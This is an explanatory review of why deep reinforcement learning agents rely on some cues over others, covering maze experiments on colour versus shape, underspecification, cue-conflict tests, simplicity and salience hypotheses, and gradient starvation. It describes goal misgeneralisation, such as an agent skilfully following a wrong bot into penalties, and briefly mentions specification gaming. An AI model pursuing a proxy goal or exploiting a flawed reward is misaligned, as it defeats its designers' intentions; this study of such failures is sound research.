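# Salient features and out-of-distribution generalisation in deep reinforcement learning: why agents rely on some cues over others

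## What does it mean for an agent to rely on one cue rather than another?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network controls an agent, such as a video game character or a robot arm, and after each batch of attempts a training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to reward more likely. Agents trained this way can perform very well in the situations they practised and still do something nobody wanted in a new one. This often happens because of a coincidence in the training environment. If the coin in a platform game is always at the right-hand end of the level, an agent that has only learnt to run right will seem to have learnt to go for the coin until someone moves it.

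A cue (many papers write "feature") is a property of the observation or the situation on which an agent's behaviour can depend, such as the coin's position, colour or shape. When several cues predict reward equally well in training, the agent may come to rely on any of them, and its behaviour shows which only in an environment where the cues favour different actions.

### Learning from pixels

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviews a formalism in which an environment has a state at each moment. The agent takes an action, a transition rule gives the next state, and a reward function assigns a number to the step. The agent often sees only an observation rather than the full state, and in most experiments on cues this observation is an image. A policy maps each observation to probabilities over actions. The goal of training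 is a policy with a high return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode. Later rewards are usually discounted, which makes the return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

One example is a maze game that recurs throughout this literature. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) describe the version they started from in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent, drawn as a mouse, receives a 64 by 64 pixel image with red, green and blue values for each pixel, and it can move in four directions. Reaching the goal object gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. There are no other rewards, and the episode ends after 500 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.999 in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At that value, a reward of 10 received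 after 100 steps is worth about 9.05 at the start, so shorter routes have a slightly higher return.

A convolutional network processes the picture, which it receives as 12,288 numbers with no labels identifying objects or their colours and shapes. It slides small filters across the image, each of which responds to a local pattern such as an edge or a patch of colour, and later layers respond to arrangements of those patterns. The network feeds two outputs, an actor that gives the action probabilities and a critic that gives a single number estimating the future reward from the present position.

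Most of the maze experiments train the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and making several passes of small updates on it. For each action, it estimates an advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic estimated. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20 per cent, in one round.

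### Why many levels teach skill and leave the goal open

An agent that practises in one fixed maze can get by on a memorised sequence of moves. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built Procgen, a set of 16 simple games whose levels are generated by a program. A random seed determines each level's layout, graphics and the starting places of objects. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels outside the set. Agents trained on small sets performed much worse on the new levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. Agents trained on levels in a fixed order became competent over the first several levels, but when tested on random sequences, they showed that they had learnt almost nothing about the game in general.

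Varied training levels force an agent to learn to navigate, but only across the features that the level generator varies. Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents on 100,000 levels, and in one version the goal was always a yellow diagonal line. The walls, the background and the line's location changed from level to level, but the line's colour and shape did not, so another million such levels would have added no information about which of those two features the agent should follow.

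After training, they put the agents in new mazes that held a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. (The outcome needs some unpacking and comes later.) This is an out-of-distribution environment, one of a kind that did not occur in training, and the interesting thing about it is how little the training reward has to do with what the agent ought to do there. Consider some rules an agent might have learnt:

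| Rule | Reward in every training maze | With a red line and a yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Go to yellow things | 10 | Goes to the gem |
| Go to lines | 10 | Goes to the line |
| Go only to yellow lines | 10 | Has no target |
| Go to any object | 10 | Goes to whichever is handier |

Each training maze contains exactly one object to reach. An agent following any of the four rules takes the same route to that object and receives the same reward of 10 at the same step. The four rules therefore produce equal returns in each level and on average.

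If the designer had instead written a reward function that gave 10 for touching anything yellow, or 10 for touching any line, every reward in every training episode would have been the same. PPO uses the reward function only through those rewards, so the advantages and updates would also have been the same, and training with the same random seed would have produced the same network. The designer's intentions about colour and shape therefore could not have affected the agent. If agents still choose consistently between the gem and the red line, something other than the reward must explain it.

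In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, 3 and 7 satisfy $x + y = 10$, but so do 9 and 1, and rechecking the equation does not help choose between them. Underspecification causes harm when the equally good models behave differently on other kinds of data. D'Amour and colleagues tested for this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records. They varied aspects of training that did not affect ordinary test scores, such as the random seed, and found that the resulting models diverged on stress tests.

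They distinguish this from the case in which a misleading cue improves the training score. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a network that learns to diagnose from such photographs may need the ink to get the best possible score. In the maze, a rule based on lines alone would have been enough to get the best possible score.

In an underspecified task, the cue an agent comes to rely on depends partly on chance, through the seed, and partly on inductive bias, meaning anything in the architecture, input format or learning algorithm that favours one fitting solution over another. Retraining with different seeds helps to tell these apart. If the choice of cue changes from seed to seed, chance plays a large part in it, whereas a choice that persists across many seeds suggests a bias in the set-up. An agent can also rely on both cues to some degree, since a network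 can add up evidence from colour and from shape. The rules in the table are then the extremes of a range.

### Wrong goals and lost agents

A proxy is a cue or goal that correlates with reward in training but may not elsewhere. Which cue is the proxy depends on what the designer intended. Yellow is the proxy if the mouse was supposed to collect lines, but the line shape is the proxy if it was supposed to collect yellow things.

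An agent that has learnt a proxy can fail while still acting skilfully. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing effective, whatever its goal. In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited them in that order, so following the bot earned reward. When the researchers turned the agent's picture upside down, it had a capability failure and got stuck near the top of the map. Goal misgeneralisation occurred when they left the picture alone and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed this bot past the obstacles, collecting penalty after penalty, and scored worse than if it had stood still.

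The reward in that experiment was correct throughout. The companion article *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such cases from specification gaming, where a system exploits a poorly chosen reward.

Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when a policy earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is, on average, better explained as the pursuit of some goal than as the output of an unoptimised policy, which they call a device. To compare the two explanations, one assigns a prior probability to each possible goal, works out how likely the observed path would be for something pursuing that goal, and adds up these likelihoods, weighted by the priors. One then does the same for a list of devices, and the explanation with the larger sum is the better one.

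They tested this on paths they constructed in a small grid world. A path that led reliably to the goal's old location, although the goal had moved, was classed as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. For a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. So the definition distinguishes the two cases correctly, at least where one can list every goal. They concede that in larger environments a sensible prior over goals is hard to find and the calculations quickly become intractable. For their game experiments, they show only that a plausible proxy fits the behaviour.

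Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new environment, since otherwise the failure is one of capability. They count an agent as having a goal if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, whether or not the network represents that goal or the agent desires it. The word "preference" should be read in the same way.

A mouse facing a red line and a yellow gem can misgeneralise only if someone has decided what it was meant to collect. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) therefore pose the broader question of how an agent's training determines its behaviour in environments it has not seen, which they call goal generalisation. This question applies even when no behaviour is the right one.

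### What a cue-conflict test measures

The red line and the yellow gem make up a cue-conflict test, in which cues that went together in training point to different choices and the experimenter records which one the agent follows. The best-known example comes from image recognition. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either cue, people named the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified by texture 77.9 per cent of the time. All four networks in the study had classified the source pictures correctly, so a failure to recognise the plain cat or the plain elephant skin could not explain the result.

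In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that a cue may win a conflict with another cue because it is more salient rather than more predictive, and that a network may depend heavily on the cue that loses. They removed cues one at a time instead. A ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture but only 28 per cent when they scrambled local shape, which looks like the opposite of the earlier finding.

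But smoothing and scrambling may not damage a picture equally. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, used blurring to suppress texture and distortion to suppress shape, and matched the two by how much they reduced the differences between categories. Losing texture then impaired all five convolutional networks they tested more than losing shape did. The dispute about images may well go on, since the answer depends on how one measures the damage. The distinction between which cue prevails and which cues a network encodes seems sound, and it also applies to mazes. An agent that always picks the gem over the red line has shown which cue prevails, but its network may still encode the other one.

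In a maze, the object an agent reaches first shows its preference, but the agent can step on the other object by accident on the way. To measure how often this happens, Ramanauskas and Şimşek put a trained agent in a small maze with its usual yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20 per cent of the time. In a choice between a gem and a line, an agent that pursues only the gem will therefore reach it first in about 80 per cent of episodes, so they treat 80 per cent as a full preference. Without this baseline, a reader would mistake the other 20 per cent for a weak preference for the line.

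The percentage also means little unless the agent can still navigate. In the same mazes, a trained agent needed 4 steps on average to reach an object, and a randomly moving one needed 96. Episodes run for up to 500 steps, so the random agent usually reaches an object and also gets a preference score. A score near 50 per cent could therefore come from a competent agent equally drawn to both objects or from one that cannot navigate. Episode length distinguishes the two, though imperfectly, because an agent that does well in most mazes and gets stuck in the rest can have a poor average. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say this happened rarely.

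Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, raise the same complaint about image tests. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same bias score as one that recognises 80 and 20, because the score is a ratio. Brown and Young avoid this problem in their mazes by running 100 episodes for each pair of objects and counting how often the agent reaches each object first and how often it reaches neither within 200 steps.

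## What do the simplicity and salience hypotheses claim, and where do they disagree?

Papers on the subject offer two main explanations of why agents trained with many different seeds keep choosing the same cue when following any of several would earn full reward. According to the simplicity hypothesis, agents come to rely on the cue that permits the simplest policy. According to the salience hypothesis, they come to rely on the cue that their input and architecture make fastest to learn from.

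The simplicity and salience hypotheses group claims from separate papers whose authors were not responding to one another. Brown and Young attribute their agents' choices to salient features and name no competing simplicity hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues combine both ideas in one sentence, expecting proxies to use features that are simpler "or more favored by the inductive biases of the model". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats shortcut bias and simplicity bias as the same thing, and its definition moves from "simpler" cues to the "easier" cue within two sentences. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) defines a cue's complexity as the number of training iterations a network needs to classify the cue correctly. Under that definition, the two hypotheses make the same claim. They can disagree only if researchers measure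 simplicity separately from speed of learning.

### Measures that could prove them wrong

A simplicity hypothesis needs a measure that one fixes before looking at what the agent chose. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, supply one for images. They start from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and define the complexity of a cue as

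$$K(\text{cue}) = \min_{f:\ \mathcal{L}(f)<\delta} K(f).$$

Here $f$ is a function from images to labels, $\mathcal{L}(f)$ is its error when the labels follow that cue, and $\delta$ is a small tolerance. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in general, so the researchers counted the parameters of the smallest network, within one family, that could learn the labels with under 1 per cent training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, and no network they tried was large enough. When they trained classifiers on pictures in which all four cues were equally valid, all three architectures relied on colour more than on the other cues.

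Their explanation uses a result about random networks. If a network's parameters are drawn at random, the probability that it computes a particular function $f$ is at most roughly $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $a$ is positive. With $a = 1$, each extra bit in the function's description halves this upper bound. Simple functions can therefore occupy far more of the parameter space, and training is more likely to end at one of them. However, a particular simple function may still be rare, because the formula gives only an upper bound. The formula also applies to randomly drawn parameters, whereas training adjusts them using gradients.

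*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the right answer, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The salience hypothesis predicts that a network will rely on the more available of two equally predictive cues. The classifiers in the paper did so, and they could even rely on a less predictive cue over a more predictive one if it was available enough.

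One could test this hypothesis by training some agents with only the first cue informative and others with only the second, then counting the episodes each group needs to learn the task. The hypothesis fails if agents trained with both cues informative consistently follow the one that took more episodes to learn. Inferring learning speed from which cue agents end up following would make the test circular.

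Both hypotheses, as stated, imply that a single cue determines what the agent does, which is probably too strong. Dorn, Alex and Krueger found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that the choice among them was often inexplicable. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could change which object a maze agent preferred by changing only the training seed. A more cautious version of either hypothesis would predict which cue gets more weight on average over many seeds.

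### Four meanings of "simple"

The parameter count is a proxy for how briefly the function can be described. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) instead measure simplicity by the decision boundary, which is where in the input space a classifier's answer changes. A cue is simpler if the boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify by that cue as accurately as possible.

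In 2021, some of the researchers behind the coin experiment proposed that running to the end of the level is simple in terms of actions, since the agent only has to move as far right as it can. But during training, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right take much the same actions, so the advantage of running right must be that the policy needs less of the image to produce them. Other writers use "simple" to describe a goal that can be stated with few conditions.

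These four senses can rank the same two cues differently. Suppose an agent must choose between a left and a right door, and only one gives a reward. A sign on the wall has between 1 and 100 stripes and glows at a brightness between 1 and 100. In training, the left door has the reward exactly when the number of stripes is even. This is also exactly when the brightness is between 12 and 19, between 31 and 44, or at least 80. The agent can therefore get full reward by using either cue alone.

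| Sense of "simple" | Stripes | Brightness | Simpler cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | One test: is the number even? | Five cut-off values | Stripes |
| Simple boundary | The answer changes 99 times between 1 and 100 | The answer changes 5 times | Brightness |
| Simple actions | Same door every time | Same door every time | Neither |
| Simple goal | "The door that goes with even numbers" | A list of three bands | Stripes |

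A network would probably learn the brightness rather than the stripes. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues note that gradient-based training can fail completely on patterns that alternate like the stripes when there are many regions. A programmer would find the stripes much easier to deal with, so a hypothesis that measured simplicity by the shortest program in an ordinary programming language would be wrong if the network learned the brightness.

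Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent may also learn a proxy because it is denser than the intended goal, meaning that the agent encounters it more often. They compare this to evolution, which selects for descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love. Density is separate from simplicity and salience, because an agent has more chances to learn a frequent subgoal even if its cue is complicated and hard to see. Density cannot explain a choice between colour and shape in the yellow-line maze, because the two cues appear together in every training picture.

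### What makes a cue salient to a network

Size and contrast matter, and Hermann and colleagues control them with a factor they call amplification. Each cue has a value $z_i$ and contributes $\alpha_i w_i z_i$ to the input, where $w_i$ is a fixed random direction and $\alpha_i$ is the amplification. Raising $\alpha_i$ increases the cue's effect on the input without changing how well the cue predicts the answer. In pictures, the equivalent of amplification is the number of pixels an object covers.

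An agent's network can receive a much poorer image than the one a person sees. The maze game shows people a 512 by 512 pixel view but shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that this shrinking made line objects invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20 per cent of the time. A person watching the full-size game would have no reason to suspect that the line was harder to see.

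Colour encoding also affects salience. The network receives images as red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue. On a black background, a yellow line shows up in the red and green channels, while a red line shows up only in the red channel. A network that has learnt to find its goal in the red channel gets a signal from both lines. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that their agents were largely relying on one channel in this way, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary.

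Replacing the three channels with hue, saturation and brightness would make pure red and pure yellow differ only in hue. A network that detected its goal by brightness could then no longer tell red from yellow, even though the objects had not changed.

A network's architecture affects how easily it can use the information in its input. *Neural Redshift* (2024) describes networks trained on coloured handwritten digits with different scaling factors and activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's input into its output. The networks learnt the colour more easily at small values of the scaling factor and the digit more easily at intermediate values.

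Hermann and colleagues also vary a cue's "nesting" by passing it through layers of a random nonlinear network before it enters the input. The trained network has to undo this scrambling, so a deeply nested cue is less available and takes a more complex function to extract. Availability in their sense therefore overlaps with simplicity, and amplification separates the two better.

How easily a network learns a cue also depends on what it has already learnt. When Brown and Young trained agents on one goal and then another, features of the first goal kept some of their value. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents also came to value the new feature much less than they would have without the shared one. For example, an agent that already goes to red things has little left to learn from the cross shape when its new goal is a red cross.

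Because of these differences, what stands out to a person is a poor guide to what stands out to the network. People see the picture at high resolution, cannot consciously separate yellow into red and green, and recognise a gem because they have seen one before. It is better to view the observation at the network's resolution, one colour channel at a time, although this still doesn't account for the architecture and earlier training.

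### Cases where the predictions differ

In the table below, simplicity is a property of the cue itself, such as the length of the rule needed to follow it. Salience is how quickly a given network learns from the cue. All the cues are equally predictive in training.

| Test case | Simplicity predicts | Salience predicts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple, conspicuous cue against a complex, faint one | The simple cue | The conspicuous cue | They agree |
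| Equally complex cues of unequal contrast | Nothing | The cue with more contrast | Only salience gives an answer |
| A complex but conspicuous cue against a simple but faint one | The simple, faint cue | The conspicuous cue, if the network learns it faster | They disagree |
| The same cues after a change of encoding | The same choice as before | Whichever cue is now faster to learn | They disagree if the order of speeds has changed |
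| The same cues after different earlier training | The same choice as before | The cue that earlier training has made faster to learn | They disagree if the order of speeds has changed |
| A constant direction of movement against a visible object | The direction, if simple actions count | Nothing from size, contrast or colour alone | Only simplicity gives an answer without further measurement |

Hermann and colleagues amplified a cue by multiplying it by a constant, which corresponds to the case of unequal contrast. This hardly changes the complexity of the rule that uses the cue, yet their networks relied more on the amplified cue. This is good evidence that simplicity alone doesn't explain which cues networks rely on, at least for classifiers. But it doesn't show that networks would rely on a more salient cue over a simpler one.

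The complex but conspicuous cue is the most informative case but also the easiest to get wrong, because a network may still learn slowly from a large, bright object whose meaning depends on an intricate pattern. An experimenter would have to confirm that the network learns the conspicuous cue faster than the faint one before the result could count for or against either hypothesis.

If the computer stores colours in a different format, what the simplicity hypothesis predicts depends on where one measures simplicity. "Is it yellow?" is still the same question about the maze, but the shortest function that answers it from the stored numbers can change. Someone who measures simplicity on those numbers makes it partly relative to the network's input, and may well expect the agent's choice to change too.

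### An Occam's razor for goals?

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. In *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a write-up of a summer school discussion, StefanHex and Julian_R (2022) suspected that training applies something similar to goals, because a complicated goal requires more of the network's parameters to have particular values. In a space with three parameters, a goal that fixes one leaves a surface of solutions, while a goal that fixes two leaves a line. A training algorithm that moves through this space until it finds a good solution is more likely to run into the surface than the line.

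They applied this to the coin game and to a grid world where an agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it. Shields protect the agent from the monsters, and after training it kept collecting shields even when the monsters were gone. This outcome fits their suggestion, because "collect shields and apples" is a simpler goal than "collect apples, and collect shields while there are monsters".

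Their way of judging simplicity is weak. For the coin game, they compare "pick up coin and go to end of level" with "go to the end of the level". The first description contains the second, so it must be longer. If the first goal is written as "pick up the coin", the wording no longer favours either goal. The argument about surfaces and lines may be right, but it requires counting parameters rather than words. They offered it as a guess and had no time to test it.

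One of their proposed tests was to perturb a trained network, retrain it and see what kind of solution it reached. Scimeca and colleagues had run a similar test on image classifiers the year before. Networks that relied on colour returned to it even after large perturbations, whereas those that relied on shape, size or orientation increasingly ended up relying on colour as well. This supports the idea that solutions based on simple cues occupy more of the space, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for agents' goals.

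A reader of the 2022 discussion replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how many solutions of each kind exist. A large region of solutions makes little difference if training reaches a solution outside it first. This objection is closer to the salience hypothesis, because it implies that the speed of learning determines which solution the network finds.

The two ideas come together in Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as finding the shortest total description of the training labels, which has two parts: the cost of describing the model and the cost of describing the labels with its help. They estimate the cost of the model by training on more and more examples and adding up the extra error along the way:

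$$\text{model cost} \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{q_N(y_n \mid x_n)}{q_n(y_n \mid x_n)}.$$

Here $x_n$ is an input and $y_n$ its label, $q_n$ is the model after training on the examples before number $n$, and $q_N$ is the final model. If the network learns a cue quickly, the early models soon do as well as the final one and the sum stays small. A simple model is thus one that this network learns from few examples. When two cues predict the labels equally well, the second part of the description is the same length for both, so the choice depends on which model has the shorter description. Earlier training can shorten a model's description, because the network already contains some of what the model requires.

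On this view, salience is one kind of simplicity, measured relative to the network. Changing the encoding or the earlier training can make a cue simpler, so the hypotheses no longer differ on those rows of the table. This seems the most defensible version of the simplicity hypothesis, but it loses much of the original appeal because a designer can no longer work out which cue is simpler by thinking about the task, and has to train networks to find out.

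It is also uncertain how well the measure applies to agents. Marty and colleagues tested it on classifiers, whose training examples do not depend on what the network does. An agent collects its own experience, so an early tendency to approach yellow things affects what it sees next and may change how hard other cues are to learn.

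## Why does a neural network learn some features before others?

Measuring a cue's simplicity by how quickly a network learns it does not explain why the network learns it quickly. One reason is the cue's size in the input. A two-weight classifier is enough to show how size affects learning speed.

### Two cues and two weights

Suppose each training example has a label $y$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the classifier receives two numbers, $x_1 = 2y$ and $x_2 = y$. Either number reveals the label, and the rule is the same for both: look at the sign. The first number is just twice as large, as if a bright patch and a dim patch always appeared together. The classifier computes

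$$f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

and answers $+1$ if $f$ is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Both weights start at zero.

Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yf})$, which is high when $f$ has the wrong sign and approaches zero as $f$ grows with the right one. With a learning rate $\eta$, each step changes weight $i$ by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{yf}} \cdot y x_i.$$

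The fraction is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong answer, and it acts as an error signal. It starts at 0.5 and is the same for both weights. The last factor, $yx_i$, is always 2 for the first cue and 1 for the second, so the first weight grows twice as fast. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weights are 0.1 and 0.05 after one step and about 0.188 and 0.094 after two, and they stay in the ratio 2 to 1 throughout training.

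When the weights reach 2 and 1, the larger cue contributes $2 \times 2 = 4$ to the output on a $+1$ example and the smaller cue contributes $1 \times 1 = 1$. The ratio is 4 to 1 because a larger input makes its weight grow faster and is then multiplied by that larger weight. A cue eight times the size of another would contribute 64 times as much.

In a cue-conflict test where the larger cue indicates $+1$ and the smaller one $-1$, the output is $4 - 1 = 3$, and the classifier gives $+1$ a probability of about 95 per cent. It follows the larger cue even though the two cues are equally complex and equally predictive.

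Now suppose another classifier trains on the smaller cue alone until its output on a $+1$ example is also 5. Its single weight has to reach 5, and the cue contributes all 5 of the output, compared with 1 when the larger cue was present. The smaller cue contributes less in that case because the two cues share an error signal. By the time the output reaches 5, mostly because of the larger cue, the signal has fallen from 0.5 to below 0.007, so the smaller cue's weight has little error left to learn from.

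Comparing the two classifiers when each reaches 5 gives the one with only the smaller cue extra training, because the classifier with both cues gets there sooner. But if both train for the same time in very small steps, the smaller cue on its own still reaches about 3.3, more than three times what it contributes alongside the larger cue.

The starting weights and the training algorithm also matter. The table compares some variations, with training stopped in each when the output on a $+1$ example reaches 5.

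| Training | Final weights | Larger cue contributes | Smaller cue contributes | Output when the smaller cue is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues, starting at 0 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 (follows the larger) |
| Smaller cue only | 5 | none | 5 | no conflict possible |
| Both cues, starting at −1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 (follows the smaller) |
| Both cues, with Adam, starting at 0 and 0 | 1.67 and 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 (follows the larger) |

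If the larger cue starts with a weight of −1 and the smaller with a weight of 2, the cues cancel out on every training example, so the classifier's output starts at zero, as before. Training adds 2 to the first weight and 1 to the second, but the classifier still follows the smaller cue when the two conflict. It would follow the larger cue only once the output passed about 6.7, which would take about five times as much training. Random starting weights can therefore determine which of two closely matched cues a network relies on, which may be partly why Ramanauskas and Şimşek could change a maze agent's preference by changing the seed.

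Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The two weights then grow equally, and the larger cue's advantage falls from 4:1 to 2:1. Changing the loss function makes less difference. With plain gradient descent starting from zero weights, the ratio stays 4:1 for any loss that depends on the weights only through $f$, because each weight's gradient is still its input times a common factor.

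### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for this effect and describes a case where the cues differ in frequency rather than size. Every training example contains one feature, and some also contain a second. Learning the frequent feature reduces the error on all the examples, including those that contain the rare one, so the network learns the rare feature more slowly. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn a proxy because they encounter it more often than the intended goal, and this mechanism may explain how that happens.

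Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a general definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_j^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

which means that strengthening $i$ weakens the final response to $j$. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one under some simplifying assumptions. The task has two classes, the two features overlap slightly in the training examples, and the network is so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its parameters. Their "features" are directions in which the training examples vary, which need not match anything a person would name. Two cues that always appear in the same proportion make up a single direction. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly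 cover the two-cue example, or a maze in which yellow and line never separate, although the cues compete for a shared error signal there too.

They also demonstrated starvation in a nonlinear network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learnt a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just fit between the groups, the network ignored the vertical position. Longer training, a different architecture and several standard methods for reducing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

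In a larger experiment, networks had to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the shape of the digit could predict at most 75 per cent of them. The researchers coloured the digits red or green so that the colour agreed with the label in 90 per cent of one set of training images and 80 per cent of another, but in only 10 per cent of the test images. A network trained normally on these images reached 91.1 per cent accuracy in training and 23.7 per cent in the test. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0 per cent in the test, so shape was learnable.

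This is weak evidence about equally good cues, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. The remedy Pezeshki and colleagues tried is more informative. They replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which stops colour from making the network very confident and so leaves some error from which it can learn shape. Test accuracy rose to 68.4 per cent. On coloured images without digits, however, the network scored 9.4 per cent, the same as the ordinary network, so it had still learnt colour as well as shape. The researchers tuned the method on the test images and present the result only as a sign that one can influence which features a network learns.

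Their penalty depends only on the output, so it would not change the 4 to 1 ratio in the two-cue example. It could change the ratio only if the cues differed in some examples. If something similar holds for deep networks, this kind of remedy would have little effect in the yellow-line maze.

### Experiments with classifiers, 2020 to 2023

The two-cue example varies the size of the cues and keeps their complexity equal, whereas Shah, Tamuly and colleagues varied complexity in their 2020 experiments. Each of their examples consisted of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to predict the label. For one number, the sign separated the two classes. For each of the other 49, the classes occupied five alternating bands, so a network needed four cut-offs to separate them.

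To find out which numbers a trained network was using, the researchers shuffled some of them across examples, which broke their link to the label. Shuffling the simple number reduced the network to guessing. Shuffling all 49 complex numbers at once made no difference to its answers or its confidence. The result was the same with 249 complex numbers and one simple one. Networks were able to learn the complex numbers, since they reached 100 per cent accuracy from the same amount of data when the simple number was removed.

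They repeated the test with pictures of either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could classify 95.4 per cent of the pictures correctly from the vehicles alone.

Networks even ignored complex cues that were more reliable. In one data set, the simple number was right 95 per cent of the time and many seven-band numbers were right every time. The networks followed the simple number and scored about 95 per cent on new data. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. In the two-cue example, an unreliable cue would leave errors from which the network could learn the other cue. But these networks scored between 98 and nearly 100 per cent on their training data, so they had probably memorised most of the examples where the simple number was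 wrong, which would have removed the error from which they could have learned the better cues.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. They note that the result holds even when the gap between the two classes is much narrower for the simple cue than for the complex one, so a larger input can't be the whole explanation. It still doesn't favour simplicity over salience as an explanation, because the simple cue was presumably also faster to learn.

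The salience hypothesis needs a measure of how easy a cue is to extract before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) came close to providing one in *What shapes feature representations?*. They passed pictures of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours through networks with random weights, then trained a simple linear classifier to read each property from the upper layers. The classifier did best with colour, then shape, then texture. They also trained networks on pictures in which two of the properties predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was easier to read than shape when those two were predictive, and shape was easier to read than texture when those two were. In some layers, the less readable property had become harder to read than it was before training.

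The order in the untrained networks therefore matched the outcome of training. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because with only two pairs of properties, an unrelated measure would have had a one in four chance of doing as well. Also, even if a property can be read from a network's layers, the network's answers may not depend on it.

In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave networks 32-bit strings. Half of each string held an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract. The other half held a hard feature based on exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time. In some cases, the networks suppressed it in favour of the easy feature even when that feature was less predictive.

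In their 2021 experiment, Scimeca and colleagues found a preference for colour by training networks on pictures in which all the cues varied together. One class might contain only small red squares, and another only large blue ellipses. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures with every combination of cues and scored the answers separately for each cue, as if that cue were the right one. With three classes, a network that follows only colour scores 100 per cent on colour and 33.3 per cent, which is chance, on every other cue.

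A plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer did almost exactly this. ResNet-20, a convolutional network, kept some sensitivity to size, shape and orientation, in that order, the same order as in the parameter counts. When the researchers left colour out, size took its place. The ranking held across ten random starts, so chance had much less influence here than Ramanauskas and Şimşek found in maze agents.

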